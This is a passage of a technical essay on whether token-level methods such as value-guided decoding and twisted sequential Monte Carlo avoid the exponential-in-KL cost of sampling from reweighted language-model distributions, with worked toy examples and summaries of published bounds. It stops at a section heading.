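# Whether sequential resampling and token-level guidance escape the exponential-in-KL cost of sampling

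## The sampling problem and why its cost grows exponentially with KL divergence

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and a program draws one of them. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses. People often want a somewhat different distribution. For example, a developer may want responses that users would rate highly, while a safety tester may want the rare harmful ones. They can train the model further, or they can leave it unchanged and use extra computation during generation to sample from a reweighted version of its distribution.

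The simplest way to sample from a target distribution is to generate many complete responses from the distribution one has and keep the good ones. The number of responses needed grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions. Several newer methods, such as value-guided decoding and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, intervene at every token instead, and under some assumptions they need far less computation. Researchers have good arguments both that these methods remove the exponential growth and that they move it to another part of the process.

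### The target distribution

Call the original model the base model and write π_ref for its distribution. A response y consists of H steps, each of them a token or a block of tokens, and H is called the horizon. A score τ(y), which is never negative, marks how much weight a complete response should get. The target distribution is the base model's distribution multiplied by this score and rescaled to sum to one:

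π*(y) = π_ref(y) · τ(y) / Z

Z is the average score of a response from the base model. Computing it exactly means adding up a term for every possible response, and there are exponentially many, so in practice Z is unknown. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls the task of drawing from π* "test-time alignment". It assumes that one can sample the base model's next token after any prefix and look up the score of any finished response. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning from human feedback, automated searches for harmful outputs, filling in missing text, and reasoning problems where a verifier judges the answer can all be framed this way.

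The score usually takes one of two forms.

- **Exponentiated reward.** Here τ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where r is a reward and β is a temperature. A small β concentrates the target on high-reward responses. This π* is also the distribution that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, which is the usual objective when developers fine-tune a model on human preferences. Sampling from π* would therefore deliver, without any training, what the fine-tuning aims at.
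- **A yes/no constraint.** Here τ(y) is 1 if the response passes some test and 0 if it fails. The target is then the base model conditioned on passing, and Z is simply the pass rate. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, treat mathematical problem-solving this way, with a correct final answer as the test.

Sampling from π* is harder than finding one good response. The target spreads its probability over all the correct responses, in proportion to their probability under the base model. A program that always returned the same correct proof would therefore sample from π* poorly, even though it would satisfy a user who needs a proof.

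### Weights and distances

The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y), which equals τ(y)/Z, is the importance weight of a response. It measures how much more often the target produces y than the base model does. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over responses drawn from the target:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π* of log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) )

If the base model passes a yes/no test with probability p, every passing response has the same weight, 1/p, so the KL divergence is log(1/p), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For a test that the base model passes once in a thousand tries, the KL divergence is about 6.9 nats.

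Judging whether a sampler has succeeded also requires a measure of error in its output. The standard choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a sampler is within 0.05 of the target in total variation, the probability that a response has any given property differs from its probability under the target by at most five percentage points.

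### What whole-response sampling costs

Importance sampling draws N complete responses from the base model, weights each one, and uses the weighted collection to approximate the target. To produce a single response, it picks one from the collection with probability proportional to its weight. Z cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one, so the raw scores τ(y) are enough.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, worked out how large N has to be. Write K for the KL divergence of the target from the base model. With N = exp(K + t) samples, the average error in estimating the target mean of a function is at most the function's root-mean-square size under the target times

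exp(−t/4) + 2·√P( log ratio > K + t/2 )

where the probability refers to responses from the target. In the other direction, with only exp(K − t) samples, they bounded the chance that importance sampling gets even the constant function 1 approximately right. That chance is small once t is large, provided the log ratio rarely falls far below K. They proved a matching pair of results for weights rescaled to sum to one. So about exp(K) samples are both necessary and sufficient, as long as the log ratio stays close to its average.

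Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, gave a short heuristic argument for why the cost must be exponential. Reweighting N equally weighted samples can move them at most log N nats from equal weighting, and they reach that limit only when one sample has all the weight. If the target is more than log N nats from the base model, no choice of weights can represent it. Turning this argument into a theorem takes some care, but N must still reach roughly exp(K).

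The sharpness of the threshold depends on how much the log ratio varies. Chatterjee and Diaconis's simplest example has a fair coin as the base and a biased coin as the target, which is equivalent to exponentiating a fixed reward for each head. Over N flips, the KL divergence grows in proportion to N, while the typical fluctuation of the log ratio grows only like √N. They found the same scaling for a chain of magnetic spins in which each spin interacts with its neighbours. In both cases, the threshold becomes sharper relative to the KL divergence as the system grows. Many language-model targets plausibly behave similarly, but tokens depend on each other over long distances, so the coin result does not guarantee it.

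When the log ratio varies widely across responses, exp(K) draws can be far too few. Suppose a target matches the base model almost everywhere but puts a fraction ε of its probability on responses whose log ratio is K/ε. Its KL divergence is about K, but getting even one of those responses from the base model takes about exp(K/ε) draws. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) proved that this is essentially the worst case. For any target with KL divergence K, about exp(K/ε) draws are enough to come within total variation ε of the target, and some pairs of distributions require nearly that many.

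This literature also often uses the largest weight and the chi-squared divergence to measure mismatch. Exact rejection sampling, which accepts each draw with probability proportional to its weight until one is accepted, depends on the largest weight because the acceptance probability cannot exceed one for any response, however rare. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average weight under the target, minus one, also controls the mean squared error. For the constant function, that error is exactly the divergence divided by N.

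These measures can differ by many orders of magnitude. For 100 flips, with a fair coin as base and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as target, the KL divergence is about 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 samples. The chi-squared divergence is about 2.8 million, and the largest ratio, which belongs to the sequence of 100 heads, is about 4×10^14. Someone who needs an exact sample by rejection needs about 4×10^14 draws, while someone who will accept a small error needs a number much closer to 3,700. All three figures grow exponentially with the number of flips, but at different rates.

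Any exact variant of rejection sampling must examine, on average, at least as many draws as the largest ratio of target probability to base probability. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, considered any procedure that examines independent draws one by one and uses only the draws seen so far to decide when to stop. If it examines E draws on average, it can output responses from a given set at most E times as often as the base model does. An exact sampler must match the target's ratio on every set, so E must be at least the largest ratio. Rohatgi and colleagues call this largest ratio over whole responses the sequence-level coverage, C_seq.

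It is not always obvious that a sample is too small. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis plotted the error estimate that practitioners commonly compute from the samples, and it was small while the real error was not. This can happen because the responses that carry much of the weight have not been drawn yet, so the estimate cannot account for them. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggested watching the share of the total weight held by the heaviest sample, which tends to stay large until the sample size passes the threshold. When a few samples hold nearly all the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy, a million responses may be only as useful as two or three.

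### An example with three tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. The vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the base model picks each with probability 1/3 at every step, regardless of what came before. The target allows only responses that contain no c.

A response of length H survives with probability (2/3)^H. Every surviving response has weight (3/2)^H, so the log ratio is constant and the KL divergence K is exactly H·ln(3/2), or about 0.405 nats per token. The threshold is therefore as sharp as possible, and the largest ratio equals exp(K).

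| Horizon H | KL divergence (nats) | Average whole-response draws per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 58 |
| 50 | 20.3 | 6.4×10^8 |
| 100 | 40.5 | 4×10^17 |

At a million responses per second, a single success for the last row would take about 13,000 years, even though the rule is easy to follow.

Abandoning each attempt at the first c barely helps. It cuts the average attempt from 100 tokens to about three, but the program still needs 4×10^17 attempts because each new one discards the good tokens that came before the c. If the program instead keeps the prefix and redraws only the c, each position takes 1.5 draws on average, the whole response takes about 150, and the result is an exact sample from the target.

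### From a product to a sum

The gap between 150 and 4×10^17 comes from how probabilities combine along a sequence. The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, under the target as well as under the base model, so the ratio between the two is also a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over responses from the target gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

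KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = Σ over steps h of the average of KL( π*(next token | prefix) ‖ π_ref(next token | prefix) )

where each average runs over prefixes drawn from the target. Golowich and colleagues write out this decomposition for language models and use the KL divergence per token to measure how far a typical step moves. In the three-token example every term equals ln(3/2). A hundred small discrepancies, each of which 1.5 draws can fix, add up to 40.5 nats.

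Whole-response sampling has to get every step right at once, so the number of draws it needs grows with the exponential of the summed per-step KL divergences. This equals the product of the per-step factors, so a factor of 1.5 over a hundred steps gives 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 draws. Correcting each step separately takes only 1.5 × 100 = 150 draws. Rohatgi and colleagues make the same comparison with worst-case ratios. They define the action-level coverage, C_act, as the largest ratio of target to base probability for a single step, given the prefix. The corresponding ratio for whole responses, C_seq, can reach 2^H over H steps even when C_act is at most 2.

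A sampler can keep its computation close to the sum in the three-token problem because the latest token shows whether the response can still succeed, and all viable prefixes of the same length have the same chance of success. Most targets lack these properties. For example, the first line of a proof may look fine but lead nowhere. To choose the next token with the right probability, a sampler needs to know how well the base model's continuations would score on average. This average is called the value function, and computing it exactly is usually intractable, so step-by-step methods use estimates.

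Consider problems in which the KL divergence grows in proportion to the horizon H, as in the three-token example, so that whole-response sampling needs exp(κH) draws for some constant κ > 0. A sampler escapes this exponential growth if it can come within a fixed total variation distance of the target while the number of tokens it draws, plus the number of scores or estimates it looks up, grows at most polynomially in H. Much of the disagreement is about whether to also count the work of obtaining those estimates.

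The condition that KL grows with H matters because some long responses take few samples to obtain. If a model solves a maths problem one time in a hundred, the target is 4.6 nats away and about a hundred tries will do, whether the solutions run to fifty tokens or five thousand. If a reward always lies between 0 and some maximum R, no importance weight can exceed exp(R/β), whatever the length. In such cases the number of samples needed does not grow exponentially with H, although it may still be very large when the model almost never succeeds or β is very small. Exponential growth appears when requirements or rewards accumulate along the response. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask whether the computation needed grows exponentially or polynomially with H, and prove that in the worst case a sampler with no guidance on partial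 responses cannot avoid exponential growth.

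## How reweighting, resampling and twisting divide the work among tokens

A step-by-step sampler chooses each token with the help of the value function. Its exact form, written V*, is the average score of the finished responses that the base model would produce from a given prefix:

V*(prefix) = average of τ(y) over the base model's completions y of the prefix

If τ is a yes/no test, V* is the probability that the base model passes the test from a given prefix. The value of the empty prefix is Z, and the value of a finished response is its score τ(y). With an exponentiated reward, V* averages exp(r/β) rather than r, so a small chance of a very high reward can raise V* more than a reliable moderate reward does.

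### From values to next-token probabilities

The probability that a response from the target starts with a given prefix is the sum of π_ref(y)·τ(y)/Z over all responses y that start that way. Every term contains the base model's probability of the prefix. Taking that factor out leaves the average score of the completions, so

π*(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) · V*(prefix) / Z

The same equation holds for the prefix with one more token. Dividing the second equation by the first cancels Z and gives

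π*(next token | prefix) = π_ref(next token | prefix) · V*(extended prefix) / V*(prefix)

Rohatgi and colleagues prove this identity and note that Yang and Klein (2021) used it earlier. Yang and Klein's method, *FUDGE*, steers a language model with a classifier that predicts from a partial text whether the finished text will have a desired property. The probabilities on the right-hand side sum to one because V*(prefix) is the average of V* one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

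Suppose a model starts 90% of its proofs by induction, of which 1% are correct, and 10% by contradiction, of which 19% are correct. The value before the first line is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028. Under the target, which contains only correct proofs, induction has probability 0.9 × 0.01/0.028, or about 32%, and contradiction has about 68%. A sampler given these values can choose the first line with the right probabilities without writing any proofs.

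Multiplying the ratios V*(extended prefix)/V*(prefix) over all H steps cancels every value except the first and the last, leaving τ(y)/Z, the importance weight of the whole response. Exact values therefore split one very uneven weight into H factors, and the sampler can apply each factor when it draws the corresponding token.

In the three-token example, a prefix of length h without a c has value (2/3)^(H−h), and any prefix with a c has value zero. Appending a or b to a prefix without a c multiplies its value by 3/2, and appending c multiplies it by zero. Redrawing every c is therefore equivalent to sampling with the exact values, and it takes about 150 draws for 100 tokens.

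### Value-guided decoding

Value-guided decoding applies the identity with an approximate value function V̂ in place of V*. It builds one response:

1. Start with the empty prefix.
2. Multiply the base model's probability of each possible next token by V̂ of the prefix with that token added.
3. Draw one token with probability proportional to this product and append it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the response has H tokens.

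Dividing by V̂ of the current prefix is unnecessary because that value is the same for every candidate. A factor shared by all prefixes of the same length also makes no difference. For the three-token rule, a checker that returns 1 if the prefix has no c and 0 otherwise works as well as the exact values, even though the exact value of the empty prefix at H = 100 is about 2.5×10^-18.

Evaluating V̂ separately for every candidate token in step 2 would take a lot of computation because vocabularies are large. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that Rohatgi and colleagues use in their experiments, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so each step would take about 150,000 evaluations. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by designing the network behind V̂ to return a value for every possible next token in a single pass, much as a language model returns a probability for each.

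The alternative is rejection sampling at each step. The program draws a token from the base model and accepts it with probability proportional to V̂. If it rejects the token, it draws another. With exact values and a known maximum ratio, a token takes at most C_act draws on average, so a response takes at most C_act·H draws on average.

A program normally does not know how large V̂ can get relative to its average. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version that first estimates the average from a batch of draws, then sets its acceptance probabilities from that estimate and an upper bound on C_act. This adds constant and logarithmic factors to the number of draws. For the three-token problem at H = 100, with a total error of at most 0.01 in total variation, their formula gives a limit of about 510 draws per token, or 51,000 in all. That is far more than 150 but still far less than 4×10^17. In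 experiments with Qwen, they used a shortcut, drawing 32 candidate tokens and choosing among them in proportion to V̂.

The steps can also be blocks of several tokens. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal et al., 2023) uses a learned "prefix scorer" as V̂. The blockwise version of the method draws several candidate blocks from the base model, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. This can be a good way to find a high-scoring response, but it does not sample from the target. In the three-token example, a program that always takes the highest value and breaks ties alphabetically would write nothing but a's. To sample from the target, a program has to choose between blocks in proportion to their values.

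Long blocks bring back part of the cost of whole-response sampling, because all the tokens in a block have to be right together. With exact values, the three-token problem at H = 100 has these average costs:

| Tokens per block | Evaluations of V̂ | Tokens drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 112.5 | 225 |
| 10 | about 580 | about 5,800 |
| 100 | 4×10^17 | 4×10^19 |

Here the program draws each full block before scoring it. Blocks of two tokens require fewer evaluations of V̂, which may be worthwhile if V̂ is a large model. Blocks can also make scoring easier. Rohatgi and colleagues mention the common observation that language-model text often falls into natural segments, and that a complete segment is easier to judge than half of one.

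### Keeping track of errors with weights

When V̂ is only an estimate, value-guided decoding cannot correct its earlier choices. At each step it divides by the average of V̂ over the possible next tokens, so that its probabilities sum to one. If the values are exact, this average equals the value of the current prefix, and the factors cancel along the response. An estimated prefix value usually differs from the average by some amount, called the one-step (Bellman) error, and each step then leaves the ratio of the two as a factor in the probability of the output.

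Sequential importance sampling records these factors as weights. It generates N responses token by token from a proposal, which is any distribution over next tokens that the program can sample from and whose probabilities it can compute. Every response starts with weight 1, and after each new token the program multiplies its weight by

[ π_ref(next token | prefix) / proposal(next token | prefix) ] · [ V̂(extended prefix) / V̂(prefix) ]

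At the last token, the true score τ(y) replaces V̂. If the proposal is the base model, the first bracket equals 1, and only the ratio of the new value to the old remains.

In the product of these weights, each intermediate V̂ appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so they all cancel. The final weight is the ordinary importance weight, π_ref(y)·τ(y) divided by the proposal's probability of y, up to a constant that is the same for every response. Errors in V̂ therefore cannot bias the final weights, and a good V̂ can improve them only if it changes the proposal or the program acts on the weights before the end.

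### Effective sample size and resampling

If the program does nothing with the weights along the way, they become more and more uneven. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Four particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights 8, 1, 1 and 0, it is 100/66, or about 1.5. Under weight degeneracy, the effective sample size is close to 1, however many particles there are.

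Suppose 1,000 particles start on the three-token problem, with the base model as proposal and the no-c checker as V̂. All the survivors have equal weight, so the effective sample size is the number of survivors. It is about 17 after 10 tokens and about one after 17 tokens. The program keeps running the other 999 particles even though their weight is zero.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves this computation to the particles that still have a chance. In its basic form it works as follows:

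1. Start N particles at the empty prefix.
2. Extend each particle by one token from the proposal.
3. Weight each particle by the formula above.
4. Resample by drawing N particles from the population with replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight. Particles with high weight tend to get several copies, while those with low weight tend to disappear.
5. Reset the weights to be equal and return to step 2.
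6. After the last token, weight the finished responses with τ and pick one in proportion to its weight.

In the example, about 667 of the 1,000 particles now survive at each of the 100 positions. The whole run draws 100,000 tokens, and a program can extend all the particles in parallel.

Resampling preserves the final target even though it discards weight information. If a particle has weight w and the population's average weight is m, the particle gets w/m copies on average. If each copy is given weight m, their total weight is w on average, the same as the original's. Resampling therefore adds noise but does not systematically favour any response, and the telescoping argument still holds on average, whatever the intermediate values are. Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z for any number of particles and any choice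 of V̂.

This guarantee covers only the estimate of Z. A response picked from a finite population follows the target only approximately, with an error that shrinks as N grows. The guarantee also requires V̂ to be nonzero for every prefix that could still succeed, because resampling would otherwise remove every response that starts with that prefix.

Resampling also makes the surviving responses more alike, since copies share all their earlier tokens. In the run with 1,000 particles, a standard approximation for the ancestry of resampled particles gives about 15 different versions of the first ten tokens among the final responses. The target has 1,024 equally likely versions, and 1,000 independent samples would contain about 640 of them. This matters little to someone who needs a single response, but several separate runs are better for someone who needs a varied collection.

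To limit the loss, programs often let the weights accumulate and resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/2. With that threshold, the three-token run would resample after every second token, because the effective sample size drops from 1,000 to about 667 after one token and about 444 after two.

The effective sample size is calculated only from the current particles, so it can look perfect even when all of them have missed the important responses. The error estimate in Chatterjee and Diaconis's coin example has the same problem.

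### Twists

After each round of weighting and resampling, the population approximates an intermediate target, in which a prefix has probability proportional to π_ref(prefix)·V̂(prefix). The function V̂ is called a twist. If V̂ is proportional to V* at each length, the intermediate target is exactly the distribution of prefixes under π*. Zhao and colleagues show that such twists are optimal.

The name comes from *Twisted particle filters* (Whiteley and Lee, 2012; journal version 2014). The paper studies hidden Markov models, in which a system moves randomly from state to state and an observer sees only noisy signals. An SMC method, usually called a particle filter in this field, can estimate the probability of the observed signals. Whiteley and Lee asked how to move the particles so that the relative variance of this estimate does not grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

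They found that, within a broad class of methods, essentially one choice achieves this for a fixed number of particles. It reweights the moves of the particle system by a function that measures how much more likely a state becomes given the future observations. This function plays the same role as V*. Whiteley and Lee took the word "twisting" from research on rare events, where it already meant reweighting a random process in this way. *An Introduction to Twisted Particle Filters and Parameter Estimation* (2015) traces the specifics further back, to work on branching processes.

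In Whiteley and Lee's algorithm, only one randomly chosen particle per step follows the twisted rule, and the others move roughly as usual. Later methods use the twist more widely. Golowich and colleagues credit *The Iterated Auxiliary Particle Filter* (Guarniero and colleagues, 2017) and *Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (Heng, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) with work on choosing or learning V̂ so that the intermediate targets come close to the true ones.

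Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied SMC to language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. Their intermediate targets used fixed information about the current token or a few tokens ahead. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a network to supply the twists, so they could handle targets whose score depends only on the finished response.

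### Proposals

The proposal determines which tokens the program tries, while the twist determines which partial responses the population should contain. For a given twist, the locally optimal proposal draws the next token with probability proportional to π_ref(next token | prefix)·V̂(extended prefix), as value-guided decoding does. SMC with this proposal is therefore value-guided decoding run on N responses at once, with weights and resampling added to correct for errors in V̂.

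Substituting this proposal into the weight formula gives

weight = (average of V̂ one token later) / V̂(prefix)

The resulting weight depends on the prefix but not on the new token, so randomness in sampling that token no longer adds to the variation in the weights. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given set of twists, no other proposal gives one-step weights a lower variance. The weight then contains only the one-step error of V̂.

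The proofs by induction and contradiction show how a proposal differs from a twist. Suppose the twist is exact but the proposal is the base model. About 90% of the particles start with induction and get weight 0.36, while the rest start with contradiction and get weight 6.8. Resampling then restores the right proportions on average, 32% induction and 68% contradiction. But with only ten particles, there is a 35% chance that none starts with contradiction, and resampling cannot add one because it only copies existing particles.

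Now suppose the twist wrongly gives both openings the same value, 0.028. The locally optimal proposal for this twist chooses induction 90% of the time, and every particle gets weight 1. These equal weights don't reveal the error, because the population matches its intermediate target and the error is in the target itself. The weights will correct it only when later values reflect that most of the inductions are failing. By then, too few particles that chose contradiction may be left.

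If the twist is exact and the proposal is locally optimal for it, the particles sample the openings with the right probabilities from the start. At every step, the average value one token later equals the current value, so all the weights stay at 1. Resampling is unnecessary, and each particle is an independent, exact sample from the target. An exact twist alone does not achieve this. Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC with exact values but the base model as proposal needs at least on the order of √H particles in the worst case, while value-guided decoding needs only one.

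The locally optimal proposal covers only the next token. If the program resamples every five tokens, the best proposal would choose all five together, using the twist at the end of the block. Zhao and colleagues note that this is usually intractable because it requires a sum over all possible blocks. A related problem arises at the last token, where scoring every candidate could mean running a separate reward model on each one. They therefore use a learned approximation of the score in the proposal and correct the weight with the true score.

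### What happens with a constant twist

The final target is correct for any twist that is never wrongly zero, including a constant twist, which gives every prefix the same value. In Whiteley and Lee's setting, a constant twist gives the standard particle filter, which often works well because a new observation enters the weights at every step. A language model whose output is scored only at the end has no such observations, so with a constant twist and the base model as proposal, every weight is 1 until the last token. The locally optimal proposal does not help, because for a constant twist it is the base model.

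A program that resamples only when the weights become uneven would never resample, so it would produce N independent responses with their ordinary importance weights. This is whole-response importance sampling, which needs roughly exp(K) responses when the log ratio stays near its average. A program that resampled at every step would do slightly worse, because it would replace some of its independent responses with random copies of others. In the three-token problem, 1,000 particles would have an effective sample size of 1,000 through the first 99 tokens, but at the hundredth, all of them would almost certainly turn out to contain a c.

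## The case that good intermediate estimates make the cost polynomial

A constant twist doesn't reduce the computation that whole-response sampling requires, but exact values can eliminate nearly all of it. Suppose the base model generates H random bits and the target accepts only one string. Each bit is correct with probability 1/2, so the action-level coverage C_act is 2, while the sequence-level coverage C_seq is 2^H. For 100 bits, whole-response sampling takes about 10^30 attempts on average. Value-guided decoding with exact values takes two draws per bit, or 200 draws, and always produces the right string.

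This is the gap between C_seq and C_act·H that Rohatgi and colleagues describe. If each step has only a few options, the program can evaluate all of them instead of drawing until it accepts one. The cost is then the number of options times H, however large C_act is.

In the bit-string example, though, anyone who has the exact values already knows the string. Two papers from early 2026 prove that an approximate V̂ can still keep the cost polynomial, under different conditions on V̂.

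### A bound for SMC with estimated values

The main theorem of Golowich and colleagues covers SMC in its basic form, with the base model as proposal and resampling at every step. Write π*_h for the distribution of the first h steps of a response from the target. Write π̂_h for the intermediate target, which gives a prefix probability proportional to its base probability times V̂. The chi-squared divergence χ²_h measures the mismatch between them: it is the average of π*_h/π̂_h over prefixes from π*_h, minus one. If a program runs SMC with N particles and picks one response at the end, the distribution of that response is within

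√(C_act / N) · ( H + sum over h from 1 to H−1 of √χ²_h )

of the target in total variation distance.

C_act appears because the particles draw each next step from the base model, so the population has to be larger if the target needs steps that the base model rarely takes. The H inside the brackets accounts for the sampling noise that each step adds even when the values are exact. The sum is the extra noise from errors in the values, which put the particles in somewhat the wrong places. It stops at H−1 because the program uses the true score at the last step.

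To guarantee an error of at most δ, it is enough to have

N = C_act · (H + the sum)² / δ²

particles. If C_act and every χ²_h stay below fixed limits as responses get longer, N grows like H² and the total number of tokens like H³. The program can extend all the particles in parallel, so it still needs only H rounds of generation.

The divergence χ²_h has a simple connection to the errors in V̂. When every prefix has some chance of a nonzero score, Golowich and colleagues show that

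1 + χ²_h = (average of V̂/V*) · (average of V*/V̂)

where both averages run over prefixes from the target. Multiplying V̂ by a constant at a given length changes nothing, because the constant cancels. If some prefixes have no chance at all, the divergence also counts any weight that V̂ wastes on them.

A softer version of the three-token rule shows how large these quantities are. The base model again picks a, b or c with equal probability, but each c now multiplies the score by 0.1 instead of making it zero. A token multiplies the score by 0.7 on average, so an a or b multiplies the exact value by 1/0.7, and C_act is about 1.43. At H = 100, the KL divergence is about 24.7 nats, and whole-response importance sampling needs on the order of 5×10^10 responses.

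Suppose V̂ is twice the exact value for half of the prefixes (weighted by probability under the target) and half the exact value for the rest. Both averages are 1.25, so χ²_h is about 0.56 and its square root is 0.75. For an error of at most 0.1, the theorem requires about 4.3 million particles. At H = 1,000, the particle count rises only about a hundredfold, to 4.4×10^8, while the number of whole responses rises to around 10^107.

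With a constant V̂, 1 + χ²_h in this example is about 1.37^h, and the bound becomes exponential in H again. The theorem agrees with the earlier finding that SMC without guidance gains nothing on a target whose score is available only at the end. Resampling alone doesn't make the computation polynomial; it also needs a good V̂.

### Why the errors add up instead of multiplying

The proof shows why V̂ can be wrong by a factor of two at every step without the errors multiplying to 2^100.

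SMC estimates Z, the average score under the base model, by multiplying the average weights from each step. If each run's final population is weighted by that run's estimate of Z, the combined result matches the target exactly on average. A program that picks one response from a single run leaves out this weighting. The omission causes no error if every run gives the same estimate. Golowich and colleagues show that, in general, the total variation error is at most half the average relative error in the estimate of Z.

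The next part of the proof tracks the estimate of Z through the run. After h steps, we can define the forecast as the average final estimate we would expect given the current particles. It equals the current estimate multiplied by the population's average of V*/V̂. The forecast starts at exactly Z and ends at the program's final estimate. It is a martingale, which means that its average change at each step is zero, given what has happened so far.

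The error in the final estimate can't be larger than the sum of the sizes of these moves. Each move comes from replacing an average over all possible next steps with an average over N sampled ones. Its typical size, relative to Z, is at most

√( C_act · (1 + χ²) / N )

where χ² is the divergence at the previous length. Adding up H such terms gives the bound.

The errors in V̂ don't multiply because the weight at each step divides by the previous step's estimate. If V̂ is twice as high as it should be for a prefix at step 10, the prefix gets twice as many copies as it should, but the weight at step 11 divides by the same inflated value. The only remaining effect is that the extra copies make the sampling noisier. Value-guided decoding doesn't correct for earlier estimates in this way.

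### Average errors and worst-case errors

A learned V̂ will usually be badly wrong for some prefixes. Suppose it is 1,000 times too high for prefixes that make up 0.1% of the target's probability and exact for the rest. The average of V̂/V* is then about 2 and the average of V*/V̂ is about 1, so χ²_h is about 1, which has a modest effect on the bound. χ²_h is the same if the estimate is instead 1,000 times too low for those prefixes. Rare errors can still dominate the divergence if they are extreme enough.

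Most earlier results of this type assume that V̂ is within some fixed factor of V* at every prefix, including prefixes that almost never occur. For the V̂ in this example, that factor would have to be 1,000. Golowich and colleagues report that the method in Schweizer's *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds for Sequential MCMC Methods in Multimodal Settings* (2012) can give a bound similar to theirs when V̂ is close to V* at every prefix, and can relax that condition somewhat, but can't reach their average-case result.

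The obstacle is that Schweizer's proof controls the variance of the running estimate, and that variance can be exponentially large even when SMC works well. Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which the first step determines whether a response is the common type or the rare type. The rare type has probability 2^−n, where n is half the horizon. Every response scores 1, so the exact value is 1 everywhere. V̂ is correct for the common type, but for the rare type it doubles at each step until halfway, where it reaches 2^n, and then falls back to 1.

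At the halfway point, the rare type takes up only about half of the intermediate target, so χ²_h never exceeds 2. Most runs contain no particle of the rare type. In the few that do, the halfway estimate is enormous, which makes its variance at least about 2^n/N. These runs are too rare to affect the output much, and V̂ returns to the right value by the end. Variance weights them heavily because it squares the deviations, whereas the newer proof avoids the problem by adding up absolute deviations.

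Developers train value models on samples, which can make errors small on average but can't guarantee a small error at every one of exponentially many prefixes. A theorem that needed worst-case accuracy would therefore be of little use for such models.

### A bound based on one-step errors

Zhu and Lu measure the quality of V̂ differently. They don't compare it with V* at all. Instead they ask whether V̂ is consistent with itself from one step to the next, using two quantities:

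- ε limits the one-step error. V̂ at any prefix must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the average of V̂ one step later.
- L limits how fast V̂ changes. Adding one step to a prefix must not raise or lower V̂ by more than a factor of L.

Both conditions have to hold at every prefix. With the base model as proposal, Zhu and Lu prove that SMC comes within δ of the target in total variation if it has at least

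N = L^6 · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

particles. The only exponential term is the power of 1 + ε. If ε is at most c/H for some constant c, this term stays below e^(6c) at every length. The number of particles is then of order L^6·H/δ, and the running time is of order L^6·H²/δ.

For 100 steps, a one-step error of 0.1% multiplies the required number of particles by about 1.8, and an error of 1% multiplies it by about 370. At 10% the factor is about 4×10^24, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Zhu and Lu also prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case when the one-step error ε stays constant as the number of steps H grows.

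Their conditions are stricter than the other theorem's in most respects. If every one-step error is at most c/H, the errors from any prefix to the end of the response compound to a factor of at most about e^c, so V̂ is within a constant factor of V* everywhere. An estimate can meet the average-case condition and still be off by much more than a constant factor at some prefixes.

L can also be large for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. In the soft three-token rule, appending a c divides the exact value by 7, so L = 7 and L^6 is about 118,000. With exact values, H = 100, and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 59 million particles, compared with 1.4 million from the bound of Golowich and colleagues. If each c multiplied the score by 0.01 instead, L would be 67 and L^6 about 90 billion. C_act would rise only from 1.43 to 1.49, because it counts only increases in value. Under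 the original rule, which forbids c, V̂ is zero for some prefixes and L is infinite.

In return, the bound by Zhu and Lu depends on 1/δ rather than 1/δ². In the soft example with L = 7, it is the better of the two when the permitted error is below about 0.002.

A better proposal removes L from the particle count. If the program uses the locally optimal proposal, the sufficient number becomes

N = ((1 + ε)^4 − 1) · H² · (1 + ε)^(6H) / (2δ)

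For ε = 0.001, H = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 365 particles. The first factor goes to zero with the one-step error, and with exact values, one particle is enough.

Each particle requires more computation in this version, because its weight depends on the average of V̂ over all possible next steps. A program may be able to compute that average directly when the steps are single tokens, but it has to estimate it from extra draws when they are sentences. Including that work, and ignoring logarithmic factors, Zhu and Lu get a running time of order ε·L·H^5/δ³. When ε is about 1/H, this replaces L^6·H²/δ with L·H^4/δ³, which is smaller only if L is above roughly (H/δ)^0.4, or about 16 for H = 100 and δ = 0.1.

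When V̂ is very good, extra particles may not be worth using. Zhu and Lu prove that value-guided decoding, which does no resampling, has an error of at most 2Hε. In the example with ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that bound is 0.2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes the 365 particles.

### Why particles get in each other's way

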